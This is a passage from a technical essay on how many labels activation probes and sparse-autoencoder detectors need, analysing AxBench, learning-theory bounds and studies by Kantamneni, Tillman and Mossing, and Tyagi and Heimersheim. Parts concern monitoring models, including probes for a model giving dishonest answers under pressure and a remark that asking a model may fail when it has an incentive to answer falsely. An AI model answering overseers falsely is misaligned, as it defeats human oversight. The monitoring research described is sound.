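Rumbelow's method shows why labels used for selection need their own entry. It groups activations into regions without using labels, building each region around an activation the model produced. For each AxBench concept, it then measures how well every region separates the 144 labelled training texts and keeps the best one. On the smaller Gemma model at layer 20, the method scores 0.937, compared with 0.911 for an SAE latent chosen with labels and 0.946 for difference-in-means.

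The paper's abstract ranks this method first among "all unsupervised methods". "Unsupervised" describes the dictionary but not the detector, which needs 144 labels per concept. The results table is more precise and separates methods that use labels "at construction" from those that use them "at selection". Appapogu and colleagues make the same distinction in a footnote, where they class SAEs as unsupervised and add that labeled examples are used only to select latents afterward.

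Labels used to select a region should count the same as labels used to fit a direction. One could argue that they should count for less, because picking one region out of 5,796 conveys at most $\log_2 5796 \approx 12.5$ bits about the concept, while fitting a direction means setting thousands of numbers. But someone had to obtain 144 labeled texts in either case. If selection needs less information, it should work with fewer examples, and the label-budget curve will show that advantage, so counting its labels for less would credit it twice.

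Rumbelow's smallest dictionary gives another reason not to overinterpret selection scores on AxBench. It has only 226 regions for 500 concepts, so at least 274 concepts must share a region with another, yet it still scores 0.889. Detectors evidently don't have to be very specific to do well on these texts.

A labeled example counts once, even if a method uses it twice. If an SAE probe uses the same labeled emails to select 16 latents and then to fit weights, the budget is the number of those emails. Test examples also count if anyone uses them to choose between versions of a method. Rumbelow's 0.937 is the highest of ten test scores, which come from five dictionary sizes and two ways of representing a region. Rumbelow reports all ten, and four of the five dictionaries beat the SAE when each region is represented by an average, so the comparison with the SAE does not depend on the choice,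 though it might have with a smaller test set.

Labels used to choose a setting shared by every concept belong in $F$, since nobody has to repeat the search for a new concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues searched for settings with 72 training runs for each combination of method and objective on the Gemma 2 models, using a small development set. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models (2026)* is stricter and chooses the setting for each AxBench concept using the other 499. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their pipeline on seven Stack Exchange forums at one layer and kept four other forums and a second layer out of the tuning. In each case the labels from other concepts still count, but only once for a shared setting. When a researcher tunes a setting separately for each concept, such as the steering strength, every judged output used in the tuning counts in full.

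The number of settings tried matters too, because a method tried with 72 settings is more likely to score well by chance than a method tried with one. Wu, Yu and colleagues therefore gave each combination the same number of runs.

### Written descriptions

A description such as "references to debugging processes and tools" is not a labeled example, and there are good reasons to leave it out of the label budget. A test on a named concept cannot begin until someone has named the concept. The description is also usually short, and every method could in principle receive it.

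But a description can replace many labeled examples for a method that can use English. The prompted language model in AxBench scores 0.929 with no labeled texts, higher than the bag-of-words classifier and the label-chosen SAE latent score with 144. Its advantage varies, and in one of the four settings the SAE latent scores higher, 0.924 to 0.910. A description probably doesn't replace a fixed number of labels, since the number would depend on the concept and on the model given the description.

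It would also depend on who writes the description. The email provider facing a new kind of fraud may have three examples and only a vague idea of what they have in common. A description written at that stage could be wrong, and a benchmark cannot test for this if all its concepts start out as descriptions.

The simplest solution is to record the description separately and not convert it into labels. If one method is given the description, the baselines should be given it too. For an ordinary probe, that means having a language model turn the description into training examples, which is how AxBench produced its labels.

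### Examples written by a language model

Model-written examples are still the usual supervision for AxBench concepts. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) reuses 500 of these concepts and has the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 write 72 new matched pairs for each.

Someone who cares about human effort might reasonably treat such examples as free, since nobody reads them and 144 of them cost less than a cent. But by that standard, a method that needs only 10 AxBench examples also saves less than a cent. Sample efficiency on AxBench therefore matters only as a stand-in for sample efficiency on concepts where examples are hard to get, such as the rare misbehavior that Tyagi and Heimersheim have in mind.

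Examples written by a language model should arguably count as labels because they carry information about the concept, which comes from the description and from whatever the model already knows. A probe trained on them is an ordinary supervised learner whose labels come from a machine. Scam emails written by a model could also be tidier than real ones, and a probe may learn to detect the tidiness. Rewriting real positives, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did with spam, is an intermediate case because each new example depends on a real one.

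Whether the horizontal axis should include model-written examples depends on which examples are scarce. In a test about rare events, the axis should show the number of real labeled examples, and every method should be allowed the same number of model-written ones. On AxBench, the axis has to show the number of model-written examples because a model wrote all of them.

### An agent that writes its own examples

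In July 2026, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, presented a method that tests this rule. They gave a language-model agent tools for working with another model's activations and called the system HARP. It involves no training in the usual sense. To detect a named concept, the agent does the following:

1. It writes 25 pairs of sentences that are identical except for the concept. For gender, one pair is about a doctor who said "she" would call back and a doctor who said "he" would.
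2. In each sentence it marks the word that carries the concept.
3. It runs the sentences through the model and records the activation at each marked word.
4. It computes the difference-in-means direction $d$ between the two sides.

The score of a new text is the largest value of $a_t \cdot d$ over its tokens, where $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$.

On ten AxBench concepts, using the larger Gemma model at layer 31, the agent's direction reached an AUROC of 0.892. An SAE latent matched by description reached 0.704, and an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations, reached 0.877. When Balasubramanian and Feizi used only hard negatives, meaning texts on a related topic that avoid the concept, the agent's direction fell to 0.856 and the oracle to 0.756, while the SAE latent stayed at about 0.69. The hard-negative figures are rough because each concept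 has only two to eight such texts.

This is a zero-label method in the sense that matters to someone who wants a detector today. The user supplies only the name of the concept, and nobody has to find or label a real example.

If a person had written the 50 sentences and the rest of the procedure were the same, people would call it a supervised probe with a budget of 50. These labels are more detailed than AxBench's in one respect, because each identifies the relevant word as well as the sentence. The method therefore uses no human labels and 50 model-written ones.

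If the agent's method counts as using zero labels, so does the difference-in-means baseline on AxBench, which also learns only from texts that a language model wrote from a description. The baseline scores 0.921 at the same layer, but this is an average over 500 concepts and cannot be compared directly with the agent's score on ten. Balasubramanian and Feizi did not run difference-in-means with AxBench's own labels on their ten concepts, so it is unclear whether 50 minimal pairs are better or worse than 144 looser examples.

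The result also doesn't show that SAEs do badly at detection, because the SAE received only a description while the agent's direction used 50 labeled sentences. In AxBench's averages for this layer, choosing the latent with labels raises the SAE's score from 0.659 to 0.907. A fairer test would select the SAE's latent using the agent's own sentences.

The agent runs on GPT-4o mini, the same model that wrote AxBench's texts. The training and test examples therefore both reflect how one model writes about each concept, which may make the agent's sentences more useful here than they would be if people had written the test texts.

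### Unlabeled data

Balasubramanian and Feizi estimate that the SAEs they tested against were trained on about a billion activations. None of those activations had a label, and the resulting dictionary is used for every concept. Counting them in the label budget would make the axis meaningless, since one SAE would use more than any probe could.

Still, unlabeled data gives the SAE information that an ordinary probe never receives. A baseline can use such data too. For example, an evaluator could estimate from unlabeled text how the activations vary, summarize this in a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and replace difference-in-means with

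$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$$

This gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot anyway, and it needs no extra labels. If it matched the SAE at small budgets, the SAE's advantage might come from the unlabeled data rather than from its dictionary of concepts.

Rumbelow's regions scored higher than the SAE and required roughly a thousandth of the tokens used to train it. A comparison that listed only labels would omit this difference in data, which is another reason to record the amount used.

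Unlabeled data can also contain hints about the test. In another experiment, Balasubramanian and Feizi asked their agent to identify the main subjects of congressional bills by searching a database of activations. The database had few legal documents, and the agent did poorly until they added some. They rightly present this as an advantage over SAEs, which would need retraining. But they chose those documents, which had no labels, because they knew the test was about law.

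### A label ledger

An evaluator can keep these sources apart by filling in a table for each method before drawing the curve. The last column gives the entries for Balasubramanian and Feizi's detection method.

| Source of information | In the label budget? | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | Yes | Number, author, and whether labels cover texts or single words | 25, model-written, single words marked |
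| Negatives made or checked for the concept | Yes | Number, and whether they are matched to the positives | 25, matched |
| Shared negatives | No, if every method may use them | Size of the pool | None |
| Labels for choosing a latent, layer or setting for this concept | Yes, unless already counted | Number, and how many options they decided between | None reported |
| Labels from other concepts, used for shared settings | No | Total labels and number of concepts | None reported; same prompt for every concept |
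| Written description | No | Exact wording, and which methods receive it | One short description |
| Unlabeled data | No | Amount, source, and reason for choosing it | None for detection |

The label budget is the sum of the first, second and fourth rows. It is 50 for the agent and 144 for difference-in-means on AxBench, all model-written in both cases. The two methods can therefore go on the same curve, with the agent's sentences as one more way to use a budget of 50.

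## Why learned features might save labels, and why they might not

Picking one SAE latent from a list can take fewer labels than finding a direction in thousands of dimensions. This is the usual argument for expecting SAEs to save labels, but the standard way of calculating the advantage greatly exaggerates it.

### Counting hypotheses

Suppose one of the 16,384 latents in the SAE for the spam task is active on spam and on nothing else. The learner then only has to find that latent, and its candidate classifiers all have the form "spam if latent $i$ is active". Learning theory calls this set of candidates the hypothesis class, $H$.

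Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, prove a bound for this situation. The learner sees $m$ randomly drawn labeled examples and picks any hypothesis that gets them all right. Call a hypothesis bad if its error rate on new examples is above $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis gets a random example right with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, so it survives all $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that any of them survives is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

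$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

For 10% error at 95% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, which gives $(9.70 + 3.00)/0.1 = 127$ labels. The size of the dictionary matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. A dictionary 64 times as large, with about a million latents, needs 169 labels.

An ordinary linear probe has infinitely many candidates, so this formula doesn't apply. The standard substitute for $\ln|H|$ is based on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions it is $d+1$. Gemma-2-9B's activations have 3,584 dimensions, so the VC dimension is 3,585. Even if coin flips decided the labels of 3,585 typical emails, some linear classifier would fit them all. The number of labels that guarantees a low error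 grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so by this reckoning an ordinary probe needs thousands.

*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) shows that the number of labels logistic regression needs can depend heavily on the penalty used. With an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to zero, that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs. With an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, it grows at least linearly in the worst case. In a simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant input, the L1 version's error barely rose as the total number of inputs increased to 1,000, while the L2 version's error approached 50%.

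The difference is that the L2 version is rotationally invariant, which means its predictions stay the same if we rotate all the inputs. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) explains that such a method does equally well on every rotated version of a problem, so it cannot take advantage of the fact that the answer lies along one of the axes. Difference-in-means has the same limitation. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) extends this work to logistic regression on yes-or-no labels.

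An L1 penalty on the raw activations would not solve the problem, since there is no particular reason for spam to lie along one of their 3,584 axes. An SAE provides a new set of axes, and the hope is that concepts lie along them.

Even then, the advantage shrinks quickly if the concept needs several latents. There are about 134 million ways to choose two latents from 16,384, which raises the bound from 127 labels to 217. Choosing 16 raises it to about 1,276, not counting any labels needed to fit the weights.

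### Why dimension is a poor guide

Comparing 127 with 3,585 is misleading, partly because they measure different things. The first is a number of labels that is always enough if a perfect latent exists, while the second measures how flexible linear classifiers are. More importantly, the VC argument assumes the least favorable data and a learner that might return any classifier that fits its examples. In practice, training a probe favors some of those classifiers over others, and real activations are easier to learn from than the worst case.

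A regularized probe tends to find a boundary with a wide margin, meaning a large gap between the boundary and the nearest example. If all the data lie within a radius $R$ and the margin is $\gamma$, we can replace the VC dimension with a quantity of order $(R/\gamma)^2$. When the margin is a fifth of the radius, $(R/\gamma)^2$ is 25, whether the activations have 3,584 dimensions or 3 million. Ng similarly remarks that irrelevant inputs hurt support vector machines, a kind of wide-margin classifier, because they spread the data out without widening the margin, which increases $R/\gamma$. *Distribution-Dependent Sample Complexity of Large Margin Learning* (2012) makes this precise with a "margin-adapted dimension" that depends on how the data are distributed.

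Trained networks often separate concepts so widely that a handful of examples is enough to tell them apart. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) tested an image network trained on 1,000 categories on pairs of categories it had never seen, such as coatis and numbats. The classifier averages the activations of each category's examples and assigns a new image to the nearer average, which is difference-in-means with the cutoff halfway between the averages. It was right 92.0% of the time with one example of each category and 98.6% with five. With an untrained network, or with the raw pixels, accuracy was about 50 to 65%. The activations had 2,048 dimensions, so we would have expected failure in every case from a VC argument.

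Sorscher and colleagues also derive a formula for the accuracy. In a simple case, both concepts are equally spread out, and they vary in directions unrelated to each other and to the line between their centers. With $n$ examples of each, the accuracy is then about

$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,s\sqrt{D\,n}\right)$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The separation $s$ is the squared distance between the centers, divided by the average squared distance of an example from its own center. $D$ is the effective number of dimensions in which examples of a concept vary. If $s$ is 0.5 and $D$ is 36, one example of each concept gives 93% accuracy and four give 99.9%.

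For a given $s$, a larger $D$ improves accuracy, the opposite of what one would expect from the VC dimension. The quirks of a training example are spread over many directions, so a new example is unlikely to share them. In *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024) report that support vector machines and nearest-neighbor classifiers did no better than the simple averaging rule in these tests. *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (2021) uses a different argument to reach a similar conclusion, that an object with a "compact" representation in a network can be learned from a few examples or even one.

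The formula also shows why the results of Ng's simulation differed so much. With one relevant input among 1,000, the distance between the classes is tiny compared with the spread within them, and $s$ is about 0.0025. Even with 50 examples of each class, the formula predicts an accuracy of only about 60% for difference-in-means.

An SAE could save many labels if a concept is faint in the activations but a latent isolates it. If examples with and without the concept are already widely separated, an ordinary probe needs only a few labels, so an SAE can't save many.

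### False winners

The counting argument also assumes that the learner has enough labels to recognize the right latent. With very few, useless latents can look perfect.

Take three spam emails and three ordinary ones, and a latent whose value has nothing to do with spam. If there are no ties, all 20 ways of dividing the six ranks between the two groups are equally likely. In one of them, every spam email ranks above every ordinary one. The latent therefore gets a perfect AUROC with probability 1/20, and about 819 of 16,384 such latents will do so. With $n$ emails of each kind, the expected number of these false winners is

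$$\frac{16{,}384}{\binom{2n}{n}}$$

This is about 1.3 for eight of each and 0.09 for ten of each. These numbers double if the rule also accepts latents that rank all the spam below all the ordinary mail.

The expected number holds even if latents are correlated, but correlated latents tend to win or lose together, so the actual number varies more. If we treat them as independent, we can work out what happens to someone who picks at random among the latents with perfect scores. Suppose that the dictionary contains one truly perfect latent and that all the others are useless:

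| Examples of each kind | Expected false winners | Chance of picking the real latent | Average test AUROC | Standard deviation across draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 819 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 65 | 1.5% | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 21% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 57% | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 96% | 0.98 | 0.10 |

The curve is flat at first, then rises steeply between about 12 and 20 labels. In that range, a mean such as 0.78 is misleading because hardly any draws score near it. About half score 1 and the rest score around 0.5. Anyone testing a method that selects a single latent should therefore plot the individual draws as well as their mean.

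Sparse activity makes this jump happen with fewer labels. About 400 of the 16,384 latents, or 2.4%, are active at a time. If every latent is active on a random 2.4% of emails, a false winner has to be active on all the spam examples, which rarely happens by chance. The expected number of false winners is about 9 with two emails of each kind and 0.2 with three. We would therefore expect an SAE probe's results to vary most at four to six labels.

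Real latents are probably somewhere between these two cases. Some are active far more often than others. With three emails of each kind, 100 latents that are each active on half of all emails would alone produce about three false winners. Averaging a latent over every token in an email also makes it nonzero much more often. But selecting latents by the difference in their average values, as Kantamneni and colleagues do, uses more information than the ranking. A real spam latent may activate strongly enough on spam to stand out from the false winners.

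The same problem affects the choice between whole methods. Kantamneni and colleagues used validation scores to choose between an SAE probe and a baseline for each task, but at the smallest budgets most methods had perfect validation scores. They broke ties in favor of the SAE probe, so they chose it most often at those budgets, where the scores provided the least evidence for choosing it.

An ordinary probe can also fit six emails perfectly by accident, in infinitely many ways. But the difference-in-means direction contains some signal and some noise from the first example onward, because the method doesn't have to pick a single candidate. Its curve should therefore rise gradually and vary less between draws.

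### When the right latent is missing or incomplete

So far we have assumed that the dictionary contains a perfect latent. Often it doesn't. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network trained on neutrino-detector data. A linear probe could predict whether the network's estimate of a particle's direction would be far off, with an AUROC of 0.925, yet no single latent passed the researchers' tests for that concept. (Those tests asked for more than a high AUROC, so this doesn't tell us how well the best latent would have ranked the examples.)

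A latent can also be narrower than the concept it is meant to detect. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that detects the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations, and it was not active at all on the French phrase. More English examples would only have supported choosing this latent.

In other cases the concept is spread over several latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. One SAE had one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase L. This is fairly harmless, since a probe on both latents can recover the concept. A less obvious problem, called absorption, affected a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 (a measure that combines false alarms and misses, where 1 is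 perfect), but it was inactive on the word "short". Another latent, specific to "short", represented the initial S instead.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption. "Short" starts with S, so an SAE without absorption would need two active latents to represent it. If the "short" latent includes some of the S direction, one is enough. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only alongside another, the latent for the more general feature stopped responding whenever both occurred. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and none matched the linear probe.

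Absorption is especially bad for label efficiency because the exceptions have to be learned one at a time. If "short" makes up 1% of the positive examples, a sample of 100 positives has a 37% chance of not including it, and the next exception may be rarer. An ordinary probe doesn't need examples of "short", because the S direction is still present in the activation.

The SAE may also fail to reconstruct the part of the activation that carries the concept. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined SAEs for Gemma 9B at layer 20, the layer used for the spam task. A linear function of the original activation predicted a large fraction of the SAEs' reconstruction error, which suggests that some of the missing information was simple enough for a larger or better dictionary to represent.

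Better dictionaries might fix some of this. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran simulations with known concepts and tested classifiers on combinations of concepts absent from training. With the true dictionary, accuracy was about 97% regardless of the number of concepts. A classical dictionary-learning method reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, against 83% for a linear probe on the activations, but it fell behind with thousands of concepts. SAEs had no consistent advantage at any size. Replacing their encoders with a slower, more exact procedure didn't help, because the directions in their dictionaries were wrong.

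On real activations, the gain from a better dictionary was much smaller. Across eight text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-2B, the classical method averaged 95.8%, the ordinary probe 95.6% and the SAE 94.6%. This result doesn't contradict the simulations, because the training and test texts in these tasks were of the same kind. It does fit Kantamneni and colleagues' caution that even a model's "true" features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

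### Early leads and low ceilings

Each of these failures should leave a mark on the label-budget curve. Suppose that a latent is active on a share $r$ of positive examples and a share $f$ of negative ones. If we use only whether it is active, its AUROC is

$$\frac{1 + r - f}{2}$$

A latent that catches 80% of spam and no ordinary mail scores 0.90. Once the learner has found it, further labels can't raise the score, so the curve flattens. If the best available latent is only loosely related to the concept, the curve flattens at a much lower score.

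Whether the latent leads before that depends on how faint the concept is. Under the assumptions of the accuracy formula above, the AUROC of difference-in-means is $\Phi(s\sqrt{Dn}/\sqrt{2})$. For the widely separated concept, with $s = 0.5$ and $D = 36$, this is 0.98 with one example of each kind, so the latent never leads. For a faint concept with $s = 0.05$ and $D = 100$, it is 0.64 with one example of each kind, 0.76 with four and 0.92 with 16. The latent would lead once the learner can reliably find it, until the curves cross at about 13 examples of each kind. If false winners delay the discovery until there are ten of each, the lead lasts for only about three more examples of each kind.

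A probe on more latents can perform better but needs more labels. With 128 latents, it can pick up the capital and lowercase L's and many of the exceptions, and its curve should keep climbing for longer than a single latent's. At small budgets, though, it has more weights to fit and more latents that can look predictive by chance. In an earlier post, signed Subhash and Josh, Kantamneni and Engels argue that the right combination should be easier to find because a token has about ten times fewer active latents than activation dimensions. They acknowledge that the information the SAE discards can outweigh this benefit, especially when no latent is dedicated to the task.

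Like an SAE probe, difference-in-means can beat logistic regression when labels are few and lose when there are many. When examples vary along the line between the two centers, its accuracy is limited however many labels it has, because it ignores that variation. Logistic regression can correct for it, as in the example of spam and capital letters, but needs more labels to do so. If an SAE probe beats logistic regression at eight labels and loses at 1,000, difference-in-means might do the same, so a fair plot needs both baselines.

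The theory thus predicts that an SAE will save the most labels on faint concepts that have a clean latent of their own. But SAE training only weakly favors such latents. If a concept appears in a fraction $p$ of the training activations and contributes a component of length $a$, a latent for it can reduce the average squared reconstruction error by at most about $pa^2$, which is very little when the concept is both rare and faint.

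One remedy is to train the SAE on text where the concept is common. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) did this with clinical text and Gemma-2-9B. The specialized SAEs had smaller reconstruction errors than general-purpose ones, and those errors contained less linear structure that a dictionary could have represented. But this remedy requires knowing in advance what kind of concept the SAE must detect, and an overseer watching for new forms of misbehavior may not know that.

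## What label-budget experiments have found

In theory, an SAE can reduce the number of labels needed for some concepts and increase it for others, so testing it takes many tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113, each a yes-or-no question about a text. They range from tasks that are easy for a language model, such as whether a piece of code is in Python, to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. On average, SAE probes brought no benefit at any label budget. Two other studies had results more favorable to SAEs, and much of the disagreement seems to come from how each study combined information across tokens.

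### A quiver of probes

Kantamneni and colleagues took Gemma-2-9B's activation at the last token of each text, after layer 20, and trained probes at 20 budgets from 2 to 1,024 labels. They wanted to know how much someone who already has ordinary probes would gain by having SAE probes as well. They call their measure the "quiver of arrows". For each task and budget, it works like this:

1. Train five ordinary classifiers on the activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbors, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.
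2. Find the one with the highest AUROC on validation data (labeled examples held back from training) and record its AUROC on the test set.
3. Add SAE probes to the choice. These use dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million latents, with 16 or 128 latents in each probe.
4. Choose again by validation score, record the test AUROC, and subtract the result of step 2.

If $B$ is the set of ordinary probes, $S$ is the set of SAE probes and $m^*(M)$ is the method in $M$ with the best validation score, then

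$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUROC}_{\text{test}}\big(m^*(B)\big)$$

The validation examples count toward the label budget, as they should. With 13 to 128 labels, for instance, the researchers split the labels into six parts and hold out each part in turn. With two or three labels, they have too few to hold any out, so they select using the training scores.

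The gain from adding SAE probes can be negative. Suppose that with eight labels the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on validation and 0.88 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.95 and 0.84. Someone choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and lose 0.04 on the test. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that adding several SAE probes at once may put SAEs at a disadvantage, because each one is another chance to pick a probe that did well on validation by luck.

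The gain is also zero whenever an ordinary probe still has the best validation score. With plentiful labels, an SAE probe performed best in only 14 of the 113 tasks. If it had raised the AUROC by 0.05 on each of those, the average over all the tasks would have risen by only 0.006. An average that barely changes could therefore hide a real benefit on a few tasks.

The average fell slightly with plentiful labels and showed no meaningful gain at any smaller budget. Dilution probably doesn't explain this, since in some settings the SAE probes had the best validation scores on as many as 40 tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probes did worse on average.

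They also made the problem harder in two other ways, by varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% and by randomly flipping up to half of the training labels. SAE probes gave no average advantage in either case. The main results also held for Llama-3.1-8B, with SAEs that a different team had trained.

The researchers used test scores at 1,024 labels to decide which SAEs to include. This shortcut favored the SAEs, which makes the negative result a little more convincing. The results at the smallest budgets deserve less weight because ties in validation scores decided so many of the choices there.

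### When the inputs change

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether SAE probes are less prone to spurious correlations. They trained probes on eight tasks with plentiful labels and tested them on altered inputs, such as texts translated into another language or texts with historical figures replaced by cartoon characters. Logistic regression usually performed better on these inputs than an SAE probe.

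The "living room" latent fails on French text because it largely detects English words, although its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", is sensible. When the researchers translated "living room" into 15 languages, the latent responded less to every translation than to the English.

Another possible reason was that the probes relied on irrelevant latents. To check this, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model rank the eight main latents for each of three tasks by how relevant their descriptions seemed, then dropped the least relevant. This raised the AUROC on altered inputs by 0.024 for the living-room task and 0.052 for a task about whether a text answers a question, but it didn't help with the third. These gains recovered only a small part of what the probes had lost. In the living-room task, the latent that o1 ranked last, supposedly about laboratory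 equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on French text. Its description may be wrong, or it may respond to some quirk of the French test.

Latents found in one language can work in others, though not equally well. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which presents SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, uses English examples to find latents that are active on toxic text, then applies them to 12 other languages. They work well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Results are better with an 8-billion-parameter model than with a smaller one. The test doesn't include an ordinary probe, so it can't show whether SAE latents transfer less well between languages than a probe direction would.

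### Asking the model

A language model can also classify a text when asked directly. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) tested this at OpenAI with GPT-4o on four tasks: detecting harassment, detecting violence, telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, and judging whether a movie review is positive. For each text, they asked the model a yes-or-no question and subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes". This method needs no training labels, so its AUROC appears on the plot as a horizontal line.

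This zero-label line changes how we read a label-budget curve. If an SAE probe reaches 0.80 with 8 labels and an ordinary probe needs 16, the SAE halves the number of labels needed. But if the zero-label line is at 0.90, asking the model is better than using either probe, provided the extra computation is available. Asking may be unwise, though, when the model has an incentive to answer falsely.

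Tillman and Mossing also combined the two approaches in what they call prompted probing:

1. Add a question after the text, such as "Does the passage contain violence?"
2. Run the model and record its activation at the last token, just before it would answer.
3. Train a logistic regression on these activations.

Placing the question after the text saves computation because the model can process the text once and reuse that work for other questions. Placing the question both before and after the text gave slightly better results but took more computation.

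Prompted probes generally performed best with few labels. They did better than ordinary last-token probes, especially at small budgets, and about as well as SAE probes at large ones. Part of their advantage at small budgets comes from the concept description, which the other two kinds of probe don't receive. With enough labels, all three kinds could beat the zero-label line. The margin was large for incorrect answers, where the questions came from a set OpenAI built to be difficult for GPT-4o.

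Adding labeled examples to the prompt was not an effective substitute for training a probe. Using 1 to 32 examples did not improve results, and for harassment and violence, results tended to get worse as the number of examples grew. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the long prompts may have contributed.

Tillman and Mossing's SAE had about half a million latents. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text (max-pooling), then trained a probe on the 1,000 latents that best separated the two classes. These SAE probes beat ordinary last-token probes on three of the four tasks but did worse on movie reviews at small label budgets. Using the SAE at the last token alone improved the movie-review result, so they attribute the problem to pooling. The last token's activations probably already represent the review as a whole, and the earlier tokens mostly add noise.

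The researchers also took probes that did equally well on familiar inputs and compared their performance on unfamiliar ones. SAE probes trained on English text did worse in other languages than ordinary last-token probes, while prompted probes did relatively well. The methods differed less when the researchers trained probes on single messages and tested them on conversations.

The zero-label line in this study is probably too low. Tillman and Mossing put little effort into wording the questions and didn't let the model reason before answering, so a current reasoning model would likely do better. They also note that a smaller model, fine-tuned for content moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly exceeded their best results for harassment and violence. Anyone with that much labeled data may not need a probe.

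### A handful of positive examples

With rare misbehavior in mind, Tyagi and Heimersheim tested probes trained on 1 to 10 positive examples and many more negatives. In the spam task, the negatives were 1,750 ordinary emails. In the second task, the probes had to detect when Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gives an answer that contradicts what it says when it isn't under pressure, and the negatives were 340 honest answers. The researchers compared each probe with one trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives.

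The table shows the average change from adding the extra negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUROC. Recall here is the share of positives that a probe correctly flags when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test | Positive examples | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
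| Dishonest answers | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives help most when positives are scarce, and a short calculation for difference-in-means shows why. Suppose that examples of each kind vary around their average with variance $\sigma^2$ along some direction. The noise in the difference between the two averages is then

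$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^+} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n^-}$$

With $n$ examples of each kind, the variance of the difference between the two class means is $2\sigma^2/n$. With $n$ positives and unlimited negatives it falls to $\sigma^2/n$, the same as with $2n$ examples of each kind. For the faint concept in the earlier calculation, with $s = 0.05$ and $D = 100$, unlimited negatives would raise the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84 with four positives. With 100 positives the AUROC is already almost 1, so extra negatives can improve it very little.

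Recall on the text messages fell in both budget ranges, so a better knowledge of ordinary emails doesn't necessarily help with ordinary texts.

Tyagi and Heimersheim tested 13 probe designs, including four SAE probes that combine tokens in different ways. They plot each design separately but give no figures for the gap between SAE and linear probes. The clearest difference they describe is how the probes respond to extra spam written by a language model. Averaged over all designs, performance was best with three times the original number of positives and got worse at 10 or 20 times, probably because the probes learned the language model's style. SAE probes, however, kept improving at 10 and 20 times.

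SAE probes may have kept improving for longer because even repetitive new emails help them rule out features that fit the earlier examples only by chance. Probes that compare a text with the average of each class got much worse, and Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that too many similar emails pull the average away from real spam. But a probe can improve for longer because it started lower, so the longer improvement doesn't show that SAE probes were the best choice.

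The spam test is also easier than it looks. To find out whether a probe can detect a concept the model has already learned, Tyagi and Heimersheim first had Gemma-2-9B classify each email, using a prompt with a few examples. They kept only the emails for which the model scored the correct label as more likely. On those emails, the model's own scores therefore have an AUROC of exactly 1, so no probe could beat a baseline that uses them. This limit doesn't matter for an overseer who can't trust the model's answers, but the filtering makes the results a poor guide to concepts the model has only partly learned.

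### Protein sequences

The most favorable results for SAEs come from biology, where a label can require a laboratory experiment. Tsui, Talreja and Aghazadeh (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design*, predicted how well altered versions of a protein work, for example how brightly a fluorescent protein glows. They used six datasets covering five proteins. Their budgets of 8, 24, 96 and 384 labeled sequences match standard laboratory plate sizes.

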